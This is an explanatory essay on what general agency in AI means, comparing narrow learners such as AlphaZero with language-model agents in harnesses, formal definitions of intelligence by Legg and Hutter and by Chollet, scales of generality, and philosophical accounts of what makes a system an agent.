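# General agency in AI: how it differs from learning a single task, and what current systems lack

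## What "general agency" means and the background needed

In artificial intelligence (AI), general agency is a system's ability to pursue many kinds of goals in situations it was not prepared for. Games illustrate well how this differs from skill at a single task.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached superhuman play within 24 hours in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself before it could beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. The same learning method worked for all three games, but each needed its own training. *Learning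 to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, made a collection of games that the system under test has never seen, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. The model learns from a short prompt that this is a game and that it should win. It has to work out everything else, including what the keys do and what counts as winning, from how the grid changes. The score depends on how few moves the player needs the first time it plays, so practising on the scale that AlphaZero did would defeat the purpose.

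### A working definition

Neither "general agency" nor "generalized agency" has a settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found that the term "agent" has no standard meaning. People use it for a program that calls a tool, for one that pursues an objective over many steps and for one that adapts over time. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) found no formal definition of generalizability for such agents and proposed defining it as consistently high performance across instructions, environments, tasks and domains, especially those that differ from the data used to tune the agent. An older definition, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in 2014, comes closer to the central idea. It says that a generally intelligent system should handle situations "quite different from those anticipated by its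 creators" (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025).

As a working definition, general agency is a system's ability to pursue many kinds of goals in situations nobody prepared it for. Narrow learning means getting better at a fixed task, where the designers set the goal, the inputs and the measure of success in advance.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) represents an agent's behaviour as a policy, π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of taking action a given the interaction history h and the goal g. When AlphaZero plays chess, g and the environment never change. General agency requires choosing good actions when both vary beyond anything in training. The paper also points out a practical obstacle, which is that real environments often have no easy way to start again. A chess program can lose a million games with almost no consequences, but an agent that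 manages a company's accounts can't fail that freely.

The weak point of the working definition is the word "prepared", because preparation comes in degrees and outsiders can rarely tell how much a model trained on much of the internet has had for a given task. The ARC Prize Foundation had this problem with its earlier puzzles, which consist of grids of numbers that stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 model named the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data had included a lot of the puzzle data. A high score on a supposedly new task is therefore evidence of general agency only to the extent that the task was new to the system.

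### Models, weights and training

A model is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers to the next layer. Every connection has a strength, called a weight. In training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with what the developers want and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change them.

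A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in two stages. Pre-training gives the network a wide base of information by training it on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training refines the network, often through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and has its weights adjusted to favour whatever earned the reward. AlphaZero's reward came from the result of the game. For language models, it may come from human ratings or from an automatic check on whether mathematics or code is correct. Many recent models, called "reasoning" models, have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they account for much of the progress since 2024.

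Predicting the next token is a fixed task with a fixed measure of success, so it is narrow learning by the definition above, yet it produces systems with a wide range of abilities. The science journalist George Musser asked several researchers about this in September 2026. In his *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that this task is special because nobody can predict text well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world, so mastering it brings a much wider range of abilities. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. The two positions are compatible, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about how much a finished system can do and Bach about how much experience it took to get there.

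### Context, harness and the agent loop

A language model in use works only from its weights and the text and other input it is given. Its context window limits how much input it can take into account at once. Within that window, a model can adapt to something new, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains a few sentences in an invented code along with their meanings, the model can often decipher the next one. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) distinguish methods of this kind, which are temporary and exist only in the prompt, from fine-tuning, which permanently changes the weights.

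To act, a model needs surrounding software, called a harness, which feeds it input, carries out the actions it requests and selects which past information to keep. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user wants a diagram added to the file that introduces a software project. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to display the file. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times for a single request, and it stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

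The result of the command is the observation, the model's output is the decision, and the action happens when the harness executes that output. Little persists inside the model. Codex resends the accumulated history at each pass and the model's weights don't change, so whatever the system has found out about the task is in that history. The history grows with every step. When it approaches the limit of the context window, Codex applies compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version so that work can continue.

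A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, so claims about what a model can do are often claims about the model in a particular harness. When the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its unknown games, the model scored 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and used compaction, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

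### Breadth and agency are separate dimensions

AI systems differ in how many kinds of task they can handle and in how far they act to bring something about. People often conflate these two properties when they call a system advanced, but a system can be high in one and low in the other, as four familiar cases show.

| | Not an agent, or barely one | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | AlphaZero, which plays the board game it trained on |
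| **Broad** | A language model answering one question | The same model working in a harness, to a degree |

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as a capacity, which passive systems lack, to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and its output does not affect the next input it receives. AlphaZero chooses moves for their effect on the game, but it can do so in only one game. A language model that answers one question about tax law and then stops has very little agency by this standard, even if it could have answered questions on many other subjects. In a harness, the same model can open files, run programs and respond to what happens, with no change to its weights.

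*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers some support for treating agency and generality separately, because its ranking of four systems by autonomy is quite different from its ranking by generality. It grades each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, received 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 without tools received 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car had the highest autonomy of the four, at 4, but received 2 for generality. These grades are judgements, not measurements, and the paper counts generality as part of agency, whereas the table above treats it separately.

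The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this type to other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact. That range is broader than chess but narrower than a language model's. The language model on its own is "barely" an agent, rather than not one at all, because its answers can influence what people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy for roughly the same reason. AlphaZero belongs in the narrow row as a trained system, although its learning method was broader than any single network it produced.

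Skill is also separate from generality. A pocket calculator, as Musser observes, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

### The strongest systems of late 2026, and the components of the ability

The bottom right-hand cell has changed most since 2023, when the typical AI product was a chatbot that replied to one message at a time. The strongest systems of late 2026 carry out long tasks in harnesses, where they run commands, edit files and write their own software tools as needed. They also do well in the unknown games. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and the leading Google and Anthropic models above 97%, although many other models released that autumn stayed below 11%. ARC Prize does not regard such scores as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines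 as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of the world lacks.

To see what may still be missing, it helps to take the ability apart. Researchers divide it up in different ways. The ARC Prize Foundation names exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. Lassiter and Bent use five headings: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Neither list gives a separate place to a system's grasp of its own situation, which matters once it acts outside a test. The following division covers that as well:

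- learning a new task from limited experience, as distinct from performing a practised one
- acting toward goals, which means choosing actions in light of their effects
- exploring unfamiliar surroundings and building a world model, an internal representation that predicts how they will respond to actions
- handling context, so that the right information is at hand at each point in a long task
- situational awareness, or knowledge of what one is and of the circumstances one is acting in, available for use in decisions
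- continual learning, the acquisition of lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what was there before
- pursuing goals over days or longer, and choosing which goals to pursue

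## Being good at a task versus being able to learn new ones

Performing many tasks well is different from learning a new task from limited experience, though the two are easy to confuse. Two mathematical definitions of intelligence illustrate the difference. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent on how well it does across all possible environments, while François Chollet scores a system on how little information it needs to acquire a skill.

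### Legg and Hutter: performance across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, Legg and Hutter have an agent and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent replying with an action. The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, and the rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. Goals need no separate symbol because the environment determines what earns reward. A chess environment, for instance, rewards winning.

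There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones, using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen reference computer. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A long random string has high complexity because nothing much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and the score of an agent π is the weighted sum over all environments μ:

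Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a measure that on average rewards agents for expecting 10.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

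| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.6125** |

The generalist scores higher without being perfect at any task. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it counts for little in the score, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in other environments. It therefore scores below a very crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

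### What the measure leaves out

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the score as a definition, not a test. They suggest approximating it by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can change the weights by an enormous factor. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a permissible weighting that gives a single environment 99.9% of the total weight. In that environment, the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none at all, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on that action. They showed similarly that any policy a computer can carry out,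 including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some weighting. These weightings are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the computers behind them unnatural, but they also report that an earlier attempt to define a natural one failed. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so it is hard to dismiss the later paper's conclusion that the measure is "entirely subjective" as a misunderstanding.

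The emphasis on simplicity has critics too. In the toy case, an agent that is perfect in A and B but helpless in C scores 0.75 and beats the generalist. The full measure also favors performance in simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those below 100 almost completely determines the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor altogether as a basis for the definition.

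Legg and Hutter's measure only partly accounts for how efficiently an agent learns. An agent that learns quickly from what it observes scores higher than a slow one, which they count in the measure's favour, but they deliberately leave out how much computation it uses. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. A more important omission is what happened before the test. The formula treats an agent as a rule that turns a history into an action, regardless of where the rule came from. An agent that looks up its answers in a vast table therefore gets the same score as one that works out the same answers.

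### Chollet: how efficiently a system acquires skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance. One way is to write the necessary knowledge into the program. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had in effect already worked out how to solve them.

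The other way is to add data. A program could store every situation it has met along with a good response, then handle each new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. This program can barely generalize, yet with unlimited practice data it can master any video game, because some stored situation will eventually be close enough. Adding data raises its score without improving its ability to handle something different.

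Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it started with, what it experienced and how hard it was to generalize. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes:

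skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He defines the last three quantities by reference to the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

- **Priors** are the share of that program that the system already contained before it began training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that was new to the system, added up over training. Repeating something the system has already absorbed costs nothing, but a slow learner that needs the repetition pays for it each time.
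- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the program still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the simplest program that was perfect in training.

Chollet gives a small example of the last quantity. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Being ready for surprises means keeping information that looks useless so far. This conflicts with the idea behind Legg and Hutter's weighting, that the simplest account of the past is the best guide to the future.

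For example, suppose two learners with priors of 0.1 both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If one needed experience of 0.3 and the other 0.9, the formula gives them scores of 1.0 and 0.4, whereas a test of skill alone would rate them equal.

The two definitions also differ on what "general" can mean. Legg and Hutter want a scale that favours no species. Chollet thinks that any measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and that human intelligence is quite specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet compares human intelligence to the human body, which can climb Everest but is unfit for most of the universe. He uses tasks that matter to humans as his range,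 and acknowledges that this is a choice.

### Applying the definition to AlphaZero and to a language model

Chollet's formula measures the intelligence of the procedure that produced AlphaZero's chess network. He calls the finished network a skill program, meaning the product of learning, and by his definition it has skill but no intelligence. The procedure started with modest priors, namely the rules and a search method suited to board games. Its experience was huge, at 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years of nonstop play at one game an hour. Chollet counts information rather than games, but a learner that is still improving after millions of games is still getting something new from them. Generalization difficulty was low because the matches used the same rules as the practice. The procedure therefore gets a low score, even though the network it produced plays at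 a superhuman level.

AlphaZero's training procedure turned out to be more widely useful than the network it trained. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application of AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind later adapted it into AlphaTensor, a 2022 system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices.

Language models are harder to judge because either the training process or the finished model could count as the learner. The training process starts with little knowledge and goes through more text than any person could read in many lifetimes, which makes it a very inefficient learner. But the finished model can also learn a task from its context window. In that case, its weights count as priors and its only experience is the prompt, so a model that deciphers an invented code from a few sentences has needed very little experience.

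The score depends on how new the code was. If the training data contained many similar codes, the weights already held most of the solution, so priors are high and generalization difficulty is close to zero. If the code was unlike anything in the data, the score is high. The model's size hardly matters, because Chollet's priors include only knowledge relevant to the task. His framework doesn't specify which candidate is the right one to score. It treats a frozen program as a product of learning, but allows it to have a working memory and adapt within a task. For general agency, the finished model is the better choice because it is what will have to handle unfamiliar situations.

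Nobody can compute the formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on shortest programs. Outsiders can't even estimate a language model's priors without knowing its training data. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. He designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to meet these conditions with 1,000 different grid puzzles, each with about three worked examples. It assumes only knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. Models trained on the internet don't fit that assumption, and Gemini 3's familiarity with the colour code shows how the puzzles themselves can end up in the training data.

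*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, also raises a more basic objection. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet mostly avoids this objection because he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. He wanted one that would direct research towards flexible systems. For that purpose his definition improves on Legg and Hutter's, because raising a score with more practice on the same task doesn't count as progress. It is weaker on agency, since Legg and Hutter's agent has to act and deal with the consequences, while a system can do well on Chollet's puzzles without affecting its surroundings.

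### How training on many tasks can produce a learner

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, explains how training can produce a system that can learn, even if extra data only adds skill. The system trains on so many different tasks that the best way to do well is to acquire a method for learning new ones.

A game that Legg and Hutter use for another purpose shows how this works. A player repeatedly guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess 1, and a network trained only on fair coins will learn only that. If it is then given coins that land heads 90% of the time, it will still guess 1 and be right in 18% of rounds, while guessing 2 would be right in 81%.

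Now suppose every training game uses a different pair of coins and the network can remember the rounds of the current game. No fixed guess works well across all the games, so training favours weights that make the network estimate the bias from the first few tosses and adjust its guesses. This training is still ordinary narrow learning, in which the weights change slowly over thousands of games and the measure of success is fixed. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new pair of coins using only its memory of the current game.

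In-context learning in language models seems to arise in much the same way, although nobody designed the tasks. Internet text is full of small tasks, such as word lists with translations, tables with a pattern in each row and questions followed by answers. To predict the next line of a list, a model has to work out what kind of list it is. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described pre-training in these terms, with slow changes to the weights as an outer loop and adaptation within a single text as an inner loop.

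Gato, a DeepMind system that predates the current generation of agents, shows that training on many tasks doesn't always produce a system that can learn new ones. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes it as one network with one set of weights that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned 604 tasks by imitating recorded examples, and on more than 450 of them it reached at least half of an expert's score. To teach it new tasks, however, the researchers mostly had to change its weights with further training. Demonstrations of a new task were too long for its context window, so it couldn't learn the task from examples in its prompt, as a language model can.

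Unlike Gato, which could do very different things but needed retraining to do more, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent could learn new tasks without retraining, but only within one family. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training it by reinforcement learning on a vast number of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, where hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. The agent had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. An automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. On tasks held back from training, it tried things out, discovered the rules and improved about as quickly as human players, with no change to its weights. But all of those tasks took place in the same simulated world with the same kinds of objects.

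Today's language-model agents combine some of Gato's range with some of the Adaptive Agent's ability to adapt, but it is difficult to say how far their skills carry over. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* distinguishes a general method for building agents from a general agent, two things researchers often confuse. A method may work in every field if developers supply new training data for each one, but an agent built with it may not work outside the field it trained on. One of the survey's examples is ReAct, a popular method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct can produce a good household agent and a good web agent even if the household agent is useless on the web.

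The survey's test case is an agent that developers have tuned to book flights on Delta Air Lines' website. If the agent can generalize, it should also be able to book on the site of the budget airline Frontier, where the prices, seat selection and payment steps are different. The survey found no accepted way to compare published claims of success on one scale. One study counts an agent as general because it can pick up and place objects in various indoor settings, another because it can shop, look up information and plan travel online. The survey also counts a situation as new if it was missing from the data used to tune the agent. That standard is fairly low for judging whether an agent can learn new tasks, because the underlying model's pre-training data may have included extensive information about Frontier's website.

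### Are language models already general?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that the question of generality was settled years ago. He and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. His argument, as Musser reports it, has these steps:

1. Generality is about the range of things a system can do, not how well it does them.
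2. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.
3. In a language model, this knowledge isn't confined to language. The abilities that serve prediction also serve reasoning, so users can ask for an open-ended set of things.
4. Where a model is weak, it can call on other programs.
5. So language is what he calls an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, and models became general when they acquired language.

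The first step is a reasonable choice of definition. The second has a long history. Legg and Hutter's 2007 survey of tests of machine intelligence included text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. They agreed that a program that predicted dialogue extremely well could pass for human in conversation, but they also reported a doubt about whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. A small child knows a lot about how to get around in the world, and almost none of it would help to compress an encyclopedia. A system might likewise know an encyclopedia's worth of facts and still not know how to get around.

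The argument depends mostly on the third step, which isn't true of humans, as Agüera y Arcas acknowledges. People who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so in humans these abilities are partly separate from language. He says language models have no such clean division. The variety of things they do supports him, but handling an open-ended set of requests isn't the same as handling an open-ended set of situations. A model can answer questions on thousands of subjects because people have written about them. The fourth step extends the range further, although that wider range comes from the model and its tools together.

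Joscha Bach replies that he expects a truly intelligent system to be much more compact than a human, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. This standard is demanding, since humans would fail it by definition. It also allows that an inefficient training process could produce an efficient learner, as happens in meta-learning.

The two views lead to different predictions about tasks that nobody has written about, where broad knowledge helps only if the system can also learn. As late as March 2026, even the best models scored close to zero on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The claim that the early models were already general therefore looks too strong, at least by the working definition used here. The models of 2023 were general in the range of requests people could make of them, but much less so in coping with situations that nobody had prepared them for.

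A wide range of abilities still doesn't satisfy everyone. Ben Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His complaint is as much about the level of ability as its breadth, and he considers the human level an arbitrary point.

### Scales of generality

Since both sides can be right about different degrees of generality, several researchers have proposed scales to replace the yes-or-no question. In the best known, *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems on performance, or how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality, or how many tasks it does to a given standard. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out the six performance levels, which run from "no AI" at level 0 to "superhuman" at level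 5, where a system outperforms everyone. Level 4, "virtuoso", means matching at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are virtuoso narrow systems, and the chatbots of the time were "emerging" general ones, at level 1.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality more finely than the DeepMind scale does. Their scale has five degrees above zero, running from agents that focus on specific tasks to general-purpose agents that can move between fields. AlphaGo and a Waymo car are both narrow on the DeepMind scale, but here the car ranks above AlphaGo, which makes sense because a city street is much more varied than a Go board. The extra degrees make the scale somewhat less clear. The paper describes agents in the middle of the range as able to plan and carry out goals over several rounds of action. That is an ability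 to act over time, which even a narrow chess program could have.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* offers a simpler alternative to classifying AI as either narrow or general by adding a "broad" category between them. In 2024, it placed language models somewhere between broad and general.

All of these scales have to specify how well a system must do a task before the task counts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the DeepMind definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the same definition. A system might beat the median skilled adult at 80 of 100 tasks but reach the top tenth at only 5. Its breadth would be 80 by the first threshold and 5 by the second. People who disagree about whether such a system is general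 may just be using different thresholds.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the DeepMind scale with making generality explicit and treating autonomy separately. But it finds that the scale doesn't specify exactly enough how human percentiles translate into levels, and has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests behind them. Google DeepMind has since called the scale a first step and proposed a list of human cognitive abilities to test systems against, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

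Chollet's 2019 paper uses a different scale, which grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The lowest level includes a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation, so it never meets a position it hasn't accounted for. The next level is local generalization, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalization covers a whole field of activity, including situations the system's designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks across many fields, which in 2019 he thought only living things could do.

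Of these scales, this one comes closest to measuring general agency, because a system can't move up it just by learning more tasks. On the DeepMind scale, learning new skills is only one of many abilities expected of a general system. A developer could therefore improve a system's breadth considerably by training it on hundreds more tasks, as with Gato, without making it any better at learning the next one by itself.

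## What makes a system an agent

A system that can learn a new task from a few examples may still do nothing with what it has learned. General agency also requires acting, which means choosing what to do in light of the effects. Researchers disagree about which systems do this. Four accounts cover most of the disagreement, and the same six cases help to compare them:

- a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off
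- a chess engine
- a route planner, which recommends the fastest way to a destination
- a language model answering one question
- the same model in a harness, carrying out a task
- a company

### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways for an opponent to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the electrical signals through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent that has certain information and aims to win, then works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design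 stance.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. Dennett requires the supposed beliefs to add predictive power, because otherwise the test would seem to let in everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying it "believes" it is at the centre of the civilized world and "wants" to stay there, but everyone already knew it wouldn't move, so Dennett excludes it.

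Agency on this account comes in degrees, and a thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. It has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and they are hardly about heat, because the same device could regulate the water level in a tank. If engineers let it see people shivering, taught it some geography and had it buy its own fuel, each addition would make its internal states fit fewer other jobs, until they could only be about heating that particular room.

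One objection is that agency also seems to depend on who is watching. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Martians with perfect physics could predict people in the same way. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but would miss the real fact that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is a matter of fact.

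All six cases pass this test to some degree. Drivers can predict that a route planner will avoid a closed road once it has data on the closure, and competitors predict a company's prices from what it wants and knows. The test's weakness is that it relies only on behaviour. Dennett argues that if a versatile system can be predicted reliably, this severely limits how it could work inside. His argument is convincing for a person, but much less so for a simple device.

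### Acting for its own sake

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) looks at how a system is organized. It sets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system separates itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the goals or norms of this activity come from the system, so it can fail by its own standard.

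Gas in a container lacks individuality, because the container gives it its shape. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the movement serves no goal. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism constantly rebuilds the cell, so sugar is good for it, and it swims to where the sugar is.

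The second condition was the hardest to define. Barandiaran and colleagues end up requiring only that an agent sometimes change the conditions of its interaction with its surroundings, as a person does by diving off a cliff. They can't define an agent as whatever supplies the energy, because the wind supplies most of it when a bird glides. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble, since a person who dives and a person who falls follow almost the same path.

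The full definition describes a network of processes that keep one another going and would each run down alone. The network is an agent if it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain it. It needn't be alive, because patterns of brain activity or social habits could also sustain themselves this way. But a system that only optimizes a function set from outside doesn't qualify.

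The thermostat, the chess engine and the route planner therefore do not qualify as agents. A company might, because its revenue pays the staff whose work brings in the revenue, and it will go out of business if it doesn't maintain this cycle. But its boundary is partly a legal convention, so its identity comes partly from other people.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) finds that ChatGPT fails all three conditions because people keep it running and set its training objective, and it does nothing until prompted. The paper compares the model to the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Adding memory, planning and tools brings the model closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, because its outputs then affect its later inputs. The paper still doesn't consider the result a genuine agent, since it doesn't maintain itself or generate its own norms.

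One of the paper's supporting points, that language models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them, is out of date. Programming agents now run their code, read the error messages and fix the faults without a person stepping in. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on performance, so better models don't refute it.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they choose their actions if those actions had different effects. By this definition, a company that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

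The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

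If the ice gets so bad that the mouse reaches its chosen square only 25% of the time and slides to the opposite one the other 75%, a mouse that has learned this will set off to the left in order to slide right. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would have done just as well before the ice worsened, but it would still head right afterwards.

Researchers can test whether a system is an agent by changing one part of its setup at a time and recording what else changes. If the system's rule for choosing actions changes, it is making a decision. To find its goal, they cut the links between causes and effects. Suppose a mouse crosses ice to get cheese. If its position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. It would still respond to changes in what gets it the cheese, so the cheese is its goal.

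A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes. AlphaZero's trained network fails the test for this reason. A chess engine that searches ahead is a mixed case, since it would find different moves if given different rules but would still judge positions by the old ones.

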